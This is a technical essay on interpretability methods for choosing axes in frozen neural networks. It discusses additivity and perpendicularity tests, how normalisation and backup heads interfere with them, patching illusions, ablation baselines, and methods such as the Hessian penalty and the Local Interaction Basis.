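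Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theorem on small images of two balls. In the simplest dataset, only the balls' heights varied, and the training images never showed both balls in the upper half. They scored each model by the average rank correlation between the true heights and the best-matching learned coordinates. Over ten runs, additive decoders averaged 91.5 out of 100 and unrestricted decoders averaged 70.6, although both kinds reconstructed the images well. On images with both balls high, additive decoders averaged 89.5 and unrestricted decoders averaged 73.7. An additive decoder can predict these unseen combinations for the same reason that additive single-axis effects predict a joint effect.

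Choosing axes in a frozen network is easier in one respect than learning hidden quantities, which requires ruling out curved changes of coordinates as well as rotations. If x = h(z) for a curved function h, the second derivatives of f(h(z)) contain both the curvature of f and the slopes of f multiplied by the curvature of h. A decoder's slopes could then be mistaken for curvature, which is why the theorem needs the slope and curvature vectors to be independent. In a frozen network, new axes are a linear change of coordinates, so the second term vanishes and the slopes don't matter. The single output x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ can therefore fix two axes, although sufficient nonlinearity would require at least four outputs.

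The frozen network is harder in another respect, because its later layers are already fixed and may not be additive. Lachapelle and colleagues build additivity into the learned decoder and assume that the true decoder is additive too, and their theorem depends on both. In a language model, we also have no known values, like the ball heights, to compare the result with. Even if the Hessians single out one set of axes, as they do for x₁x₂, these may not be the axes we would want to label.

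### Weaker conditions than additivity

Brady and colleagues start from the principle that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. Different concepts may then interact a little, provided the interaction is simpler than those inside each concept. If concepts may interact up to order n, the function has the form

f(z) = (a separate function of each concept) + (a polynomial of degree at most n)

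At order 1 this is ordinary additivity. At order 2 the polynomial may contain products such as z₁z₂ with constant coefficients. Brady and colleagues prove that the concepts can be recovered for orders up to 2 if the derivatives satisfy an independence condition like the one for additive decoders. They conjecture the same for higher orders.

The order-2 test, which requires mixed third derivatives to be zero, can select axes for a readout that has no additive axes. One example is x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₁x₂. Its fourth powers are additive only on the original axes, where the product x₁x₂ is not additive. But its mixed third derivatives are zero on the original axes and on no others, so the order-2 test selects those axes. However, the test accepts every basis for x₁x₂, because all third derivatives of a quadratic function are zero, just as the additivity test accepts every basis for a linear function.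 The readout x₁x₂x₃ still fails on every set of axes. On the original axes, for example, its mixed third derivative is 1.

We can also identify blocks of axes instead of single axes. For example, the Hessians of the readouts x₁² − x₂² + x₃⁴ and x₁x₂ do not commute, but they all keep the third axis separate from the plane of the other two. We can therefore label the third axis and treat the plane as one unit. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, describe such units with a graph that links two coordinates whenever their mixed second derivative is nonzero. Under their conditions, the independent units are the connected pieces of the graph, and no change of basis can split them further.

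Matthes and colleagues also rank several conditions by strength. The strongest is that units have disjoint effects at every point, which implies all the other conditions and identifies the units without requiring nonlinearity. A weaker condition allows overlap but requires the correct axes to give the Jacobian the fewest nonzero entries. For one-dimensional units, this condition always holds if each unit shares fewer than half of its outputs with the others, because mixing axes then adds more nonzero entries than it can cancel. When they trained autoencoders to penalize overlapping effects, the method worked for small overlaps, but training reached poor solutions more often as the overlap grew.

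Perpendicular effects are a different kind of condition. They concern first derivatives, and we can study them with the same argument about commuting matrices. An orthonormal set of axes has perpendicular effects at every point exactly when it diagonalises J(x)ᵀJ(x) for every x. These matrices are symmetric, so such axes exist exactly when the matrices commute. But they can give a different answer from the Hessians. For the readouts x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂,

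J(x)ᵀJ(x) = 4(x₁² + x₂²) I

so every set of orthonormal axes has perpendicular effects and none has additive effects. For the single readout x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, the original axes have additive effects and no axes have perpendicular ones.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove that perpendicular effects can determine hidden quantities if we add assumptions about the data. They use the identity function, f(z) = z, to show why perpendicularity alone is not enough. Its effects are perpendicular, and it fits any data perfectly if we give z the same distribution as the data, so a perfect fit reveals nothing about the hidden quantities. Similarly, we can describe a ball's position on a field by its distances along two sides or by its distance and direction from a point, and both pairs of coordinates have perpendicular effects, so perpendicularity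 alone cannot determine which pair to use.

The extra assumption that separates these cases is that every combination of the hidden quantities' values can occur, so the quantities fill a box, perhaps after we stretch each one. On a rectangular field, the distances along the sides satisfy this, but distance and angle do not. The quantities may be statistically dependent as long as no combination is impossible. The theorem also requires that any interaction between the quantities already shows up when they vary one at a time. This requirement strongly restricts the functions that the theorem covers and would be hard to check in a trained network.

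In experiments with 720 models and three to nine hidden quantities, models trained with a penalty on non-perpendicular effects recovered the quantities well, often almost perfectly. Unpenalised models fitted the data equally well but did not recover the quantities. Simon and colleagues also changed part of a variational autoencoder that implicitly favours perpendicular effects, and a standard disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on one image dataset and from 0.19 to 0.10 on another.

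For a frozen network, the box condition would break ties between axes by using the shape of the activations. If the activations in the example with 4(x₁² + x₂²)I filled a square, the axes would be parallel to its sides. The evidence for those axes would come from the network's input data, since single-axis interventions have perpendicular effects however the axes are rotated.

### Near-ties

Nearly equal diagonal entries make the axes unstable, just as nearly equal singular values do in the linear case. Suppose two axes have diagonal entries that differ by δ, and error adds a small off-diagonal entry η to the Hessian. Its eigenvectors then turn by an angle θ, where

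tan 2θ = 2η/δ

With an error of 0.01, the axes turn by 0.3 degrees when the gap between the diagonal entries is 2, by 2.9 degrees when it is 0.2, and by 22.5 degrees when it is 0.02. As the gap approaches zero, the turn approaches 45 degrees. This is the limit because past it each axis would be closer to the other's original direction than to its own.

Using many Hessians reduces the problem. If we choose the angle that makes the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries smallest, then for small errors

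θ ≈ Σ δₛηₛ / Σ δₛ²

where s runs over the Hessians. For independent errors of typical size σ, the typical turn is σ/√(Σ δₛ²). A hundred Hessians with a gap of 0.02 and errors of 0.01 therefore give a typical turn of about 2.9 degrees, as good as one Hessian with a gap ten times larger. But averaging helps only with random errors. Real interactions, such as those that normalisation and backup components produce, can push the axes the same way in every Hessian, and more data will not remove that.

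Axes can have a good additivity score and still be wrong because of a near-tie. With a gap of 0.02, turning two correct axes by 45 degrees creates an off-diagonal entry of only 0.01, so the right and wrong axes both look almost perfectly additive. A better check is to fit the axes separately on two halves of the prompts and compare their directions. If two axes point in different directions in each half but span the same plane, the data support a label for the plane but not for either axis. In a sixteen-dimensional subspace, one near-tie among the 120 pairs of axes is enough to make two of the sixteen labels unreliable.

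## Where real networks break the tests

Normalisation is the most widespread source of interactions that more data cannot remove. Nearly every block of a language model first rescales its input activation, so a change along one axis also changes the rescaled values along all the others.

### Normalisation

In its simplest form, normalisation divides a vector by its length. The activation (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If we remove the first coordinate, (0, 4) becomes (0, 1), and if we remove the second, (3, 0) becomes (1, 0). Removing both gives (0, 0), because real networks add a small constant that prevents division by zero.

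| coordinates removed | change in first output | change in second output |
|---|---|---|
| first | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| second | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| both | −0.6 | −0.8 |

Each removal changes both outputs, so the effects are not disjoint. The single effects add up to (−0.2, −0.6) instead of (−0.6, −0.8), so they are not additive either.

The effects overlap even for small steps. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, gives the derivative of root-mean-square normalisation, which is common in current models. Apart from constant factors, the derivative of output i with respect to a different input coordinate j is −yᵢyⱼ/‖x‖, where y is the normalised vector and ‖x‖ is the length of the original one. This is zero only if yᵢ or yⱼ is zero.

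Rotating the axes does not help. Let x₁, …, xₖ be coordinates along any orthonormal axes of the subspace, and let c be the length of the rest of the activation, which stays fixed. A readout that is linear in the normalised vector has the form

f = (w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ + b) / √(x₁² + … + xₖ² + c²)

If s is the sum under the root, the mixed second derivative for axes i and j is −wᵢxⱼ/s^(3/2) wherever xᵢ = 0. Additive effects require this to be zero for every xⱼ, so wᵢ must be zero, and the same argument applies to every other axis. With every wᵢ equal to zero, the mixed derivative is 3bxᵢxⱼ/s^(5/2), so b must be zero too. So if a readout of this form depends on the subspace at all, no set of orthonormal axes has additive effects on it.

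The failure can still be small. Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 12), which has length 13, and the subspace holds only the first two coordinates. Removing the 3 raises the second output from 0.308 to 0.316. This side effect is about 4% as large as the drop in the first output, whereas it was a third as large when the activation was (3, 4). Removing the 12 multiplies both of the other outputs by 2.6.

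Some language models have one direction that accounts for most of an activation's length, as the 12 does in the example. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that up to 99.9% of the variance in middle-layer activations can lie along one direction. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries at a few tokens. At those tokens, ablating the dominant direction should change the length and so rescale everything else through normalisation, while ablating any other axis should barely change the length. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* treats normalisation as approximately linear in GPT-2 Small, an early open language model, because the scaling factor varies little between texts. That is reasonable for unmodified activations, but an ablation can change the factor more than ordinary variation between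 texts does.

### Backup and joint requirement

Other mechanisms connect a few coordinates much more tightly. In the earlier example, max(x₁, x₂), a high value of either coordinate is enough for a high output, whereas min(x₁, x₂) is high only when both coordinates are.

| readout, starting at (1, 1) | remove x₁ | remove x₂ | remove both | interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
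| min(x₁, x₂) | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The two patterns trade places if we start at (0, 0) and patch in values of 1 instead.

With two coordinates, additive axes still exist, but they are not the ones we would want to label. With u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 as before, the maximum is (u + |v|)/√2 and the minimum is (u − |v|)/√2, so the axes turned by 45 degrees are additive for both. With three coordinates, no axes at any angle make the maximum additive. The graph of max(x₁, x₂, x₃) has a crease where x₁ = x₂, but only where x₃ is smaller than both, whereas a crease in an additive function lies where one coordinate has a fixed value and continues across the whole space, whatever the other coordinates are.

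Gong and colleagues measured a backup mechanism of this kind in GPT-2 Small with their method, conditional co-ablation. In the task, indirect object identification, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it should complete the sentence with "Mary". Three attention heads, units that copy information from one token to another, help write that name into the output and are called *name movers*. The logit difference between the right and the wrong name averages 2.57. Removing all three name movers lowers it only to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly triple their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

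Conditional co-ablation ranks heads by how much the effect of removing each one grows once the name movers have been removed. A randomly chosen backup head ranks above a random other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. When Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with every normalisation factor fixed at its value from the unmodified run, this rose to 98%. The backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, but the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Normalisation therefore explains little of the backup, but it had made unrelated heads appear to take part.

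Other studies found interactions in some behaviours but not others. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, intervened on groups of heads in the same task and also observed the conditional backup. Of three pairs of groups, the interaction between the name movers and the negative name movers, which make the name less likely, helped most in predicting the effects of new interventions. For refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, however, an additive model explained 98.3% of the variance on new interventions, and adding pairwise interactions did not detectably improve its predictions. Khemais tested five instances of the name task in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and measured a nonzero interaction in three.

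Interactions can also make a joint effect smaller than the sum of the single effects. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied SAE features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of single cells. For pairs of features from the same biological pathway, the median "redundancy ratio" was 0.74. Kendiukhov defines the ratio loosely, but it appears to be the joint effect divided by the sum of the single effects, so additive effects would give 1. For three features at a time, the ratio fell to 0.59. Across 5,000 measurements on later features, the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of cases, about equal in 5.8% and larger in 0.14%.

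Kendiukhov concludes that the features are redundant and that the model has no logical gates that need several of them at once. The second conclusion does not follow. The minimum of two coordinates is such a gate, and ablation gives it a ratio of 0.5, because removing either coordinate lowers the output by 1 and removing both also lowers it by 1. A dormant backup, by contrast, makes the joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects. To tell overlapping features from jointly required ones, one would also have to start with the features absent and restore them one at a time.

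All these units are attention heads or SAE features, not axes of one subspace. Some of the heads are in different layers, so a later one can change its output when an earlier one is removed, whereas axes at one layer all change together. Heads are also fixed units, while we can rotate axes, which changes the size of their interaction. We therefore can't use the figures 1.9 and 0.74 to predict the values for a pair of axes. The form of the downstream function does carry over. If one axis supplies the name movers and another supplies their backups, the readout as a function of those two coordinates behaves like a maximum.

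### The patching illusion

Patching a single axis can also produce exactly the expected change by a route the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda use a very small network to show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The output does not depend on h₁, so h₁ is *causally disconnected*. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is zero for every input, so it is *dormant*.

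Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1. Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. We can also patch along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to unit length, which has no component along h₃. This adds (2, 2, 0) to the activation (1, 0, 1), giving (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. A patch uses the same vector to read the difference between two activations and to write it back. This patch reads the difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, and writes half of it into h₂, which does affect the output.

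The table shows how this affects the tests. Each row lists three perpendicular axes, not yet scaled to unit length. The last row uses a basis from an appendix to the paper.

| axes | changes in output from patching each axis |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, +4 |
| (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | +4, −4, +4 |
| (1, 1, 0), (−1, 1, −2), (−1, 1, 1) | +4, 0, 0 |

All three sets of axes have additive effects because the network is linear. The sets in the first and last rows also have disjoint effects, yet they assign the whole effect to perpendicular directions. Patching between other inputs would not help choose between them, because any two activations of this network differ along the same line, (1, 0, 1).

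Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the name task. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the hidden layer of an MLP block, then patched it between sentences that mention the two names in opposite orders. The table gives the resulting fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value, so anything above 100% means the model now tends to give the wrong name the higher logit. For comparison, the last column gives results for a direction in the residual stream.

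| what they patched | MLP hidden layer | residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| its causally connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The hidden layer has 3,072 entries and writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected. Without its disconnected part, the MLP direction loses most of its effect. If effects in this layer were additive, the other 3,071 axes of any orthonormal basis containing the direction would need a combined effect of about −55% to bring the total down to −8%. The residual stream has no subspace that leaves all later components unaffected, so Makelov and colleagues removed only the part of the residual-stream direction that the name movers do not read, and the direction kept nearly all its effect.

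The result for the MLP could mean either that the layer takes no part in the task or that it contains strong effects that cancel. Makelov and colleagues say their experiments cannot rule out the second interpretation, but they find it less likely. They argue that near-exact cancellation should be rare, and they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They also acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the small network, since the rotated basis in the table makes (1, 1, 0) the faithful axis.

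Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because h₃, the axis that was supposed to be faithful, would also count as illusory under the same check. Removing h₃'s disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

The 20% figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. The patch formula requires a unit vector, and with (0, 2, 1)/√5 the output moves to 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the apparent illusion stronger. But the connected part of (1, 1, 0) also points along (0, 2, 1), so it keeps its full effect too. Their conclusion therefore still holds in another form, because in a network with one linear output the check gives the same result for both directions. In GPT-2 Small, the connected part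 can point in any of 768 dimensions, and the check gave different results for different directions.

Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only about 4% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component that shifts the log-odds halfway is still important, since three of them together would reverse the answer. Both arguments are reasonable because they concern different readouts, the chosen name and the log-odds. The two groups are closer on the choice of axes than their papers' titles suggest, since Wu and colleagues trace the ambiguity to the lack of preferred bases in linear algebra. Makelov and colleagues advise looking for directions in the residual stream and confirming their role by other means, such as finding which components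 write to them.

### Activations that no text produces

No input to the small network can produce the patched activation (3, 2, 1), because h₂ is always zero without patching. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that such activations are hard to avoid when patching. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, for example, patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

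Patching coordinates from one natural activation into another always gives a natural activation only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values is natural, because we can build any such combination by patching in one coordinate at a time. If the set of natural activations is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

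This biases comparisons between sets of axes. If the natural activations fill a square, patches along axes parallel to its sides always stay inside it, while patches along axes turned by 45 degrees can leave it. The turned axes may then show larger interactions only because patching along them produces activations that never occur in practice. If the natural activations fill a disc, patches along any set of axes can leave it.

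In experiments, three common interventions produced activations that were further from the natural ones than matched natural samples were: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and patching with Boundless DAS. This shift can be harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, but it can also switch on a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs. In one constructed ReLU network, adding the average difference between classes A and B to an example of class B changes the output from B to A, but only through a hidden unit that no real example of A activates.

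Patching one coordinate can be especially misleading when it normally cancels with another. In another example from the same paper, the output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ equals h₂ on every natural input, so only h₃ and h₄ determine the output on those inputs. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives an output of 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Patching only h₂ from the second into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which also has an output of −1, so h₂ appears to account for the entire difference. According to the paper, such exact balance is unlikely in trained networks.

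Delisle and Tan found approximate cancellation among learned features when they traced how SAEs reconstruct massive activations. Suppose the activation is (10, 0), with the first coordinate along the dominant direction, and an SAE reconstructs it from two features that contribute (5, 5) and (5, −5). The second coordinates cancel. Removing the first feature leaves (5, −5), which changes the second coordinate from 0 to −5.

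Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much zeroing each one damaged the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In four models, removing only the sideways part of a top feature's contribution reproduced 88 to 100% of the average damage. When they removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, between 73 and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. A large ablation effect can therefore come from disturbing a balance between arbitrary features.

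### Zero, mean and patched baselines

The value that replaces a coordinate determines how far and in which direction the activation moves. Even without any nonlinearity, this can change which axis looks most important. Suppose the readout is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and the activation is (10, 4, 1). If each coordinate is replaced in turn with its value in the average activation, (10, 1, 2), axis 2 has the largest effect. If the replacement values come from another prompt's activation, (10, 4, 6), axis 3 does.

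| replacement | change from axis 1 | change from axis 2 | change from axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | −10 | −4 | −1 |
| average | 0 | −3 | +1 |
| other prompt | 0 | 0 | +5 |

Each baseline ranks a different axis highest. Zero ablation ranks the first axis highest because its coordinate is large, even though it never varies. Mean ablation ranks the second highest because its coordinate is unusually high on this prompt, and patching ranks the third highest because its coordinate distinguishes the two prompts. Khemais states more generally that, for linear readouts, patching measures a contrast between two inputs, ablation measures a level on one input, and neither measurement bounds the other.

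In a nonlinear network, the baseline also determines which unnatural states the later layers receive. Zeroing the first axis sets a coordinate that is always 10 to a value it never has, so the damage may come mostly from how later layers respond to that state. Using the average as the baseline can cause the same problem. If a coordinate is 1 on half of all texts and −1 on the other half, its average is 0, which is also a value it never has.

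### Dependence on settings and missing solutions

Some of these problems make the choice of axes depend on the experimenter's settings. The baseline is itself a setting, and unnatural states depend on the settings to the extent that other replacement values would avoid them. The patching illusion also depends on the settings. In the small network, two incompatible sets of axes have disjoint effects under patching, but both sets fail under unit steps because the dormant axes then change the output too. The same is true of a backup between two coordinates, since axes that are additive for the maximum alone may stop being additive when we add a second readout. Two research groups can therefore study the same network, make no mistakes, and choose different axes. Agreeing on the settings beforehand makes their results comparable but does not show that those settings are right.

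In other cases, no axes pass the tests exactly, whatever the settings. Normalisation prevents effects from being additive along any orthonormal basis, and taking the maximum of three coordinates prevents it along both orthonormal and slanted axes. If the natural activations fill a disc, some patches will fall outside it whichever axes are chosen. Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factor fixed, which removes one source of interaction, but the results then describe a modified network.

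When joint diagonalisation has no exact solution, we can still look for the rotation that leaves the least interaction. Such a rotation always exists, but here too the answer depends on the experimenter's choices, in this case how to weight the readouts, the prompts and the pairs of axes.

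## Methods that search for axes with separate effects

Researchers have searched for axes with small interactions since at least 2020, at first in image generators. An image generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture, so the numbers are the coordinates and the pixels are the readouts. Researchers looked for directions in z that each change one thing about the picture, such as the angle of a dog's head. Later methods applied similar ideas to language models.

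### The Hessian penalty

In 2020, Peebles and colleagues proposed penalising a generator G for the off-diagonal entries of its Hessian:

L = Σ Hᵢⱼ², summed over all i ≠ j

Each output pixel has its own Hessian, and the method uses either the largest or the average penalty across pixels. If the penalty is zero at every point, every pixel's value is additive in the coordinates, so the method can be used with the test for additive effects.

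Computing whole Hessians during training would be slow, so Peebles and colleagues estimate the penalty from random sign vectors. Each entry of such a vector v is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With two coordinates,

vᵀHv = H₁₁ + H₂₂ + 2v₁v₂H₁₂

The diagonal entries always contribute the same amount, because the square of either sign is 1. The last term is 2H₁₂ half of the time and −2H₁₂ the other half, so the variance of vᵀHv is 4H₁₂², which is twice the penalty. The same holds with more coordinates, because the products vᵢvⱼ for different pairs are uncorrelated. The quantity vᵀHv itself comes from three runs of the generator:

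vᵀHv ≈ [G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)] / ε²

Peebles and colleagues use a step ε of 0.1 and typically two sign vectors, so one estimate takes five runs regardless of the number of coordinates.

An additive function has zero variance at any step size, because flipping the sign of vᵢ only swaps the values at zᵢ + ε and zᵢ − ε, which the formula adds. But a non-additive function can also have zero variance if the step is too small. In a case of the earlier example with y₂ = max(0, x₂), the activation is (3, 1) and the axes are turned by 45 degrees. With a step of 0.1, no choice of signs moves the activation as far as the crease at x₂ = 0, so the estimated penalty is zero. With a step of √2, the expression in square brackets is 0 when the two signs agree and 1 when they differ, so the estimate detects the interaction.

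### Searching for axes in a frozen BigGAN

In most of their experiments, Peebles and colleagues trained the generator with the penalty, which changes the network itself. One experiment left the weights alone and changed only the axes, which is the same problem as choosing axes for a frozen language model. It used BigGAN, a generator that produces pictures of a chosen class, and searched for axes once with golden retrievers and once with churches. The search works as follows:

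1. Start with a random orthogonal matrix A that has as many columns as z has entries. The columns are the candidate axes.
2. Choose a random z, one column a, and a distance η between −5 and 5, and move to z + ηa.
3. Estimate the Hessian penalty at that point for the coordinates along the columns of A, averaged over the pixels.
4. Change A by gradient descent to lower the penalty, and make its columns perpendicular and of unit length again.

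In the new coordinates each Hessian becomes AᵀHA, so the search is an approximate joint diagonalisation over many pixels and many points.

A rotation cannot lower the penalty by making a Hessian smaller overall. The sum of the squared entries of a symmetric matrix equals the trace of its square, where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Since AAᵀ = I, the sum for the rotated Hessian is

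tr(AᵀHA AᵀHA) = tr(AᵀH²A) = tr(H²)

This sum does not depend on A, so shrinking the off-diagonal part grows the diagonal part by the same amount. For example, for the product x₁x₂, the original axes give two off-diagonal entries of 1, and axes turned by 45 degrees give diagonal entries of 1 and −1. The squares sum to 2 in both cases. The best perpendicular axes are therefore the ones along which the outputs curve most, measured by squared curvature. This argument needs a full set of axes. With only three axes in a sixteen-dimensional subspace, the search could choose directions along which the outputs hardly curve.

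The argument also compares axes at a fixed point. In the BigGAN search, the point z + ηa moves when the axis a changes, so the search could also lower the penalty by moving to regions where the generator is flatter.

The search found directions that rotate the dog, zoom in and out, and change the colours of the picture. The rotation direction lined up several dogs better than a direction from an earlier method by Voynov and Babenko, which trains a second network to recognise which direction has changed. But the directions were not fully separate, since extreme zooms sometimes changed the background. Some of BigGAN's original coordinates also controlled lighting, colour filtering and background removal better than the learned directions did. (BigGAN feeds some of those coordinates directly into its deeper layers.)

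Peebles and colleagues support these directions only with example images and do not score them, for instance against a random rotation. They mention that the more interesting directions, such as the rotation direction, kept appearing in the first several columns of A from different random starts. This suggests that the search is not arbitrary, but it gives little evidence about the remaining columns.

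They did measure Hessians in generators trained with the penalty. In a generator of shoes, the largest entry of a pixel's Hessian was on the diagonal in 66% of cases before fine-tuning with the penalty and in 81% afterwards. In a generator of pictures of two coloured objects, the share rose from 64% to 85%. But one coordinate in this second generator controlled the colours of both objects, although the colours vary independently in the training pictures. A diagonal Hessian allows this because it only requires the effects of different axes to add, and one axis can still change two things.

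Training also allows degenerate solutions. A generator whose output doesn't depend on z has a Hessian of zero and therefore no penalty. In a milder case, a generator trained on pictures that vary in four ways stopped responding to six of its twelve coordinates. Peebles and colleagues count this as an advantage when there are more coordinates than needed. When they applied the penalty right after a linear step, training sometimes just shrank that step's weights and separated nothing. They reduced this problem by applying the penalty after normalisation layers and at deeper layers too. Freezing the weights rules out all these solutions, which is a reason to search over axes instead of retraining.

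### Orthogonal Jacobian regularisation

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, objected that the Hessian penalty judges each output element separately. Changes in shape, size or rotation affect many neighbouring pixels together, so they argued that a method should compare the changes to the whole picture. If Jᵢ is the vector of slopes of all the outputs along axis i, their penalty is

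Σ (Jᵢ · Jⱼ)², summed over all i ≠ j and over several layers

The penalty is zero when the effects of different axes are perpendicular, so two axes can both change the same pixel. The estimate again uses random sign vectors v, but it needs only first differences because the penalty depends on the variance of the squared length of Jv, where J is the Jacobian.

A spot of light illustrates the objection. Let the spot's centre be at (x, y), and let the brightness of the pixel at (p, q) be

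B = exp(−[(p − x)² + (q − y)²] / 2)

We would probably want one axis for horizontal position and one for vertical. The Hessian penalty penalizes these axes because the mixed second derivative of the pixel, (p − x)(q − y)B, is nonzero almost everywhere. The two effects are still perpendicular, because the product of the slopes, (p − x)(q − y)B², is positive in two of the quadrants around the centre and negative in the other two, and sums to zero over the picture.

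But the new penalty does not single out the horizontal and vertical axes either. If the spot is round, any two perpendicular directions of motion pass. If it is a tilted ellipse, the directions that pass are along its length and across its width. Wei and colleagues' objection to the Hessian penalty is therefore right in this example, but whether their alternative accepts the horizontal and vertical axes depends on the object's shape.

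Perpendicular effects do not in general make the Hessian diagonal, although Wei and colleagues argue that they do so indirectly. The readouts x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂ have perpendicular effects in every orthonormal basis, as we saw, but no orthonormal basis makes their effects additive. Wei and colleagues write the squared mixed derivative in terms of products of slopes at neighbouring points, divided by two small step sizes. The ratio need not be small even when those products are close to zero.

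One score for comparing methods, *variation predictability*, is higher when it is easier to tell from a pair of pictures which coordinate changed.

| method | shoes | one object | two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary generator, original coordinates | 15.5 | 27.2 | 25.5 |
| same generator, singular axes of its first layer | 24.1 | 58.4 | 30.9 |
| generator trained with the Hessian penalty | 28.6 | 71.3 | 42.9 |
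| generator trained for perpendicular effects | 32.3 | 76.9 | 48.8 |

The second row is the most relevant to a frozen network. It comes from SeFa, which uses the singular vectors of the first layer's weights as axes and leaves the generator unchanged, so the improvement over the first row is due to the choice of axes alone. The two penalties scored higher, but they also changed the generators' weights. Wei and colleagues also repeated the search in a frozen BigGAN. Their zoom direction looked cleaner than the Hessian penalty's direction, which also rotated the dog, but the evidence is again a set of example images.

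### The Local Interaction Basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) extended the search for axes with perpendicular effects to language models. They wanted each feature in one layer to affect few features in the next, so that researchers could read the network as a sparse graph. They assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which makes the features a basis.

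The method first *whitens* the activations. It subtracts the average, rotates to the principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most), drops components that hardly vary, and rescales the others to have a variance of one. It then works backwards from the last layer. At each layer, it computes the Jacobian of the next layer's features at every data point, stacks these matrices vertically, and uses the right singular vectors of the stacked matrix as the new axes. It drops axes with almost no effect on the next layer and scales the others by their singular values.

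Whitening settles one choice that the singular value decomposition otherwise leaves to the experimenter, which is how to measure lengths and angles among activations. Suppose we multiply a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and adjust the next layer to compensate. Whitening removes the change except for a rotation, and the singular vectors turn with that rotation, so the method finds the same axes. (In the original activation space these axes are usually not perpendicular.)

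The singular vectors of the stacked table are the eigenvectors of the sum of JᵀJ over the data, so their effects are perpendicular only on average. For example, the readout x₁x₂ has slope x₂ along the first axis and x₁ along the second. Both axes change the readout at (1, 1) and at (1, −1), but the product of the slopes is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second, so the products cancel in the sum. After whitening, every rotation of the axes meets the average condition for this readout, whereas the additivity test selects the axes turned by 45 degrees. For any quadratic readout ½xᵀHx on whitened data, the sum of JᵀJ is proportional to H², so the method finds the same axes as the additivity test, except that it cannot separate two axes whose curvatures have the same size and opposite signs.

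Bushnaq and colleagues measured success by removing interactions. They called each pair of features in neighbouring layers an *edge* and scored it by *integrated gradients*, which average the slope of the later feature with respect to the earlier one along the straight line from zero to the actual activation, then multiply it by the size of the earlier feature. To ablate an edge, they recomputed only the later feature with the earlier one set to zero, and left the other features in the later layer unchanged. They then removed as many edges as they could, weakest first, while keeping the network's accuracy or loss nearly the same. If each feature affects only a few features in the next layer, few edges should be enough. They always compared their results with those for principal components, which ignore what later layers do.

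They first tried small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Such a network represents the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so a good axis should hold a single frequency. Across five networks trained from different random seeds, the results were mixed:

- Across the attention layer, the new basis needed fewer edges than principal components in all five networks, but across the MLP it needed fewer in only three.
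- In the middle layer, about 14 principal components, counted over all five networks, appeared irrelevant to the output, compared with 3 axes of the new basis.
- The number of axes dominated by a single frequency was the same or slightly lower in four networks and much higher in one (13 against 5).

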